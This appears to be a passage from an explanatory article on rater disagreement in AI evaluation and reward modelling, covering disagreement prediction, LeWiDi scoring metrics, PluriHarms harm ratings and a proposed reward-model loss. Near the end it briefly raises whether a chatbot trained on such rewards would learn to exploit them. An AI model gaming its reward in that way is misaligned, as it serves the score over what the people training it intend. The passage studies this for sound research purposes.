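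It may be easier to predict disagreement directly than to simulate each rater and compare the results. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, tried both on arguments that four raters had tagged with the human values behind them, such as achievement or security. On F1, a score that penalizes both false alarms and missed cases, simulating the raters reached at most 0.36, while a model trained directly on whether the raters had disagreed reached 0.80. Random guessing scored 0.51, but the precision published for it implies that flagging everything would have scored almost 0.7, so the gain is smaller than it looks. The study also treats any difference between the four raters as subjective, even if one of them simply made a mistake.

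Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divided items from benchmarks in which one model judges another. They found that a model judge picked a winner on 73.8% of divided pairs in MultiPref, about the same as the 73.1% on agreed pairs. They also examined the 50 prompts that their model ranked as most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. For 21 of these, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's judge always preferred the answer that complied. A model would therefore lose points for refusing such requests, even if its developer had deliberately chosen that policy.

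Removing those 21 prompts seems sensible. But removing every item that raters disagree on would also remove answers with errors that only some raters caught, and a benchmark needs those answers to test whether a model is right where people are easily misled.

### Scoring a model when there is no single right answer

If a question has no right answer, a developer can still measure how well a model predicts people's answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Learning With Disagreements competition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. One task was to predict the share of raters who gave each answer, and the other was to predict each rater's answer.

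For unordered labels, the organisers scored the predicted shares with the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares. A model that predicts 90/10 for a joke that raters split 60/40 on has a distance of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. For ordered scales, they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted votes would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. If all raters give a 6, predicting that they all give a 5 results in a Wasserstein distance of 1, and predicting that they all give a 1 results in a distance of 5. The Manhattan distance would be 2 in both cases.

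Earlier rounds of the competition used cross-entropy, which the organisers dropped because it can behave counterintuitively. For example, predicting a 60/40 split gives a loss of 0.67 when raters split exactly that way, but only 0.51 when they all chose the answer given 60%.

A model can predict the shares perfectly and still be wrong about most people. Suppose six of ten raters call the joke too cruel. If the model predicts that six will but gets only two of them right, the distance is 0 even though eight of the ten individual predictions are wrong. The table compares the best score on each data set with a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Lower scores are better, and the rows use different scales.

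| Task | Shares, best | Shares, baseline | Individuals, best | Individuals, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, from 1 to 6 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony, yes or no | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Same meaning, from −5 to 5 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Logical relation, three labels | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The largest gains came on the last two tasks, where the same four people had rated every item and explained their answers. The systems that best predicted individual raters used those explanations. An explanation can reveal the answer it supports, so these results may not carry over to raters who give no reasons. On the irony task, which had 506 raters, only the winning team predicted individuals significantly better than the baseline. That team gave its model examples of each rater's past answers, which helped a great deal, while demographic facts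 added almost nothing. Another team, which used a smaller model, did improve its predictions by including raters' nationality and ethnicity.

Part of the remaining error on irony probably comes from the small panels of about five raters per reply. If 60% of the population finds a reply ironic, a model that predicts 60% will still be 0.33 away from the votes of five random people on average. The winning score of 0.422 may therefore be closer to the best possible score than it seems. More raters per test item would help show whether it is.

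For questions of fact, a score against the votes is also misleading because a system can do better by predicting raters' mistakes. The competition's data for the logical-relation task came from the first round of VariErr, before raters reviewed their labels and withdrew some of them, so a system scored better if it predicted the mistaken labels they later withdrew.

### Predicting one person at a time

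In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models can predict individual judgements of harm. They built a data set in which the same 100 people scored 150 requests from 0 to 100. When GPT-4.1 saw a person's scores for 100 requests, its predictions for the other 50 were off by 19.6 points on average. When it saw the panel's average scores instead, the error was 25.4 points, hardly better than the 26.3 points with no examples.

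Most of the other models they tested also did better with a person's own scores. This is good evidence that using one score for everybody loses information, but some of that information may not be about values. A model can reduce its error just by learning that one person gives high scores and another gives low ones. A rater might also score technical requests by how alarming the words sound, as may have happened with the nuclear-reactor prompts. A model that learned which words alarm that rater would predict the scores more accurately, but it would be reproducing a misunderstanding.

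Demographic and psychological traits are a poor substitute for a person's past answers. In PluriHarms, these traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% with interactions between traits included. A jury selected by demographic group may therefore represent its members' views less well than the developer expects.

### Different targets for different causes

Suppose one model gives the flawed proof a 60% chance of being correct and another gives it 10%. The first model matches the raters' 6 to 4 vote exactly, while the second has a Manhattan distance of 1.0 from it. The second model scores better against the specialist's verdict, with a cross-entropy of 0.11 compared with 0.92 for the first. For the joke, the models can be compared only with the vote. A developer therefore has to know why raters disagreed before training or scoring a model on their labels.

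With the items sorted, a single reward-model loss can handle all of them:

L = Σ w_i [−t_i log σ(d_i) − (1 − t_i) log(1 − σ(d_i))].

The target t_i for each pair depends on the diagnosis. For a value disagreement, it is the share of informed raters who prefer answer A. For a question with a checked answer, it is 1 if A is correct and 0 if B is, whatever the raters said. The weight w_i is 1 for both kinds of pair and 0 for pairs the developer withholds. If eight of ten informed raters prefer the milder joke, its reward should be about 1.4 higher than the other joke's. In the pair of proofs, the correct one's reward should be higher by as much as training allows. If the company has decided on a policy about cruel jokes, it can train on that policy instead of the raters' votes and keep the votes on record.

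NUTMEG estimates raters' competence separately from differences between groups, but Ivey and colleagues used it to prepare labels for text classifiers, not reward models. Xu and Jurgens reviewed more than 110 works on learning from disagreement and found that existing models focus on differences between raters and don't sufficiently account for problems with the item or the task. A model that attributes all disagreement to the raters' perspectives will do so even when an unclear question caused it.

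Neither Siththaranjan and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on items sorted by the cause of disagreement. Both groups tested their reward models on existing answers and did not use them to train a chatbot, so their results don't show whether a chatbot would learn to exploit the rewards. In the Learning With Disagreements competition, every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, but a deployed system will mostly serve people whose ratings were not in its training data.

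A useful experiment would train two reward models on the same ratings, one using the raw votes and the other using targets set after sorting disagreements into differences in values and failures to judge. Researchers would test both models' factual judgment on proofs with planted flaws, and check how well they capture values against the votes of new raters. They would then train a chatbot with each reward model and have specialists check the chatbots' proofs. They should also missort some items on purpose to measure the effect of sorting mistakes. If an error shared by many raters were classed as a value disagreement, it would get a soft label, and the reward model would learn it as a legitimate preference.
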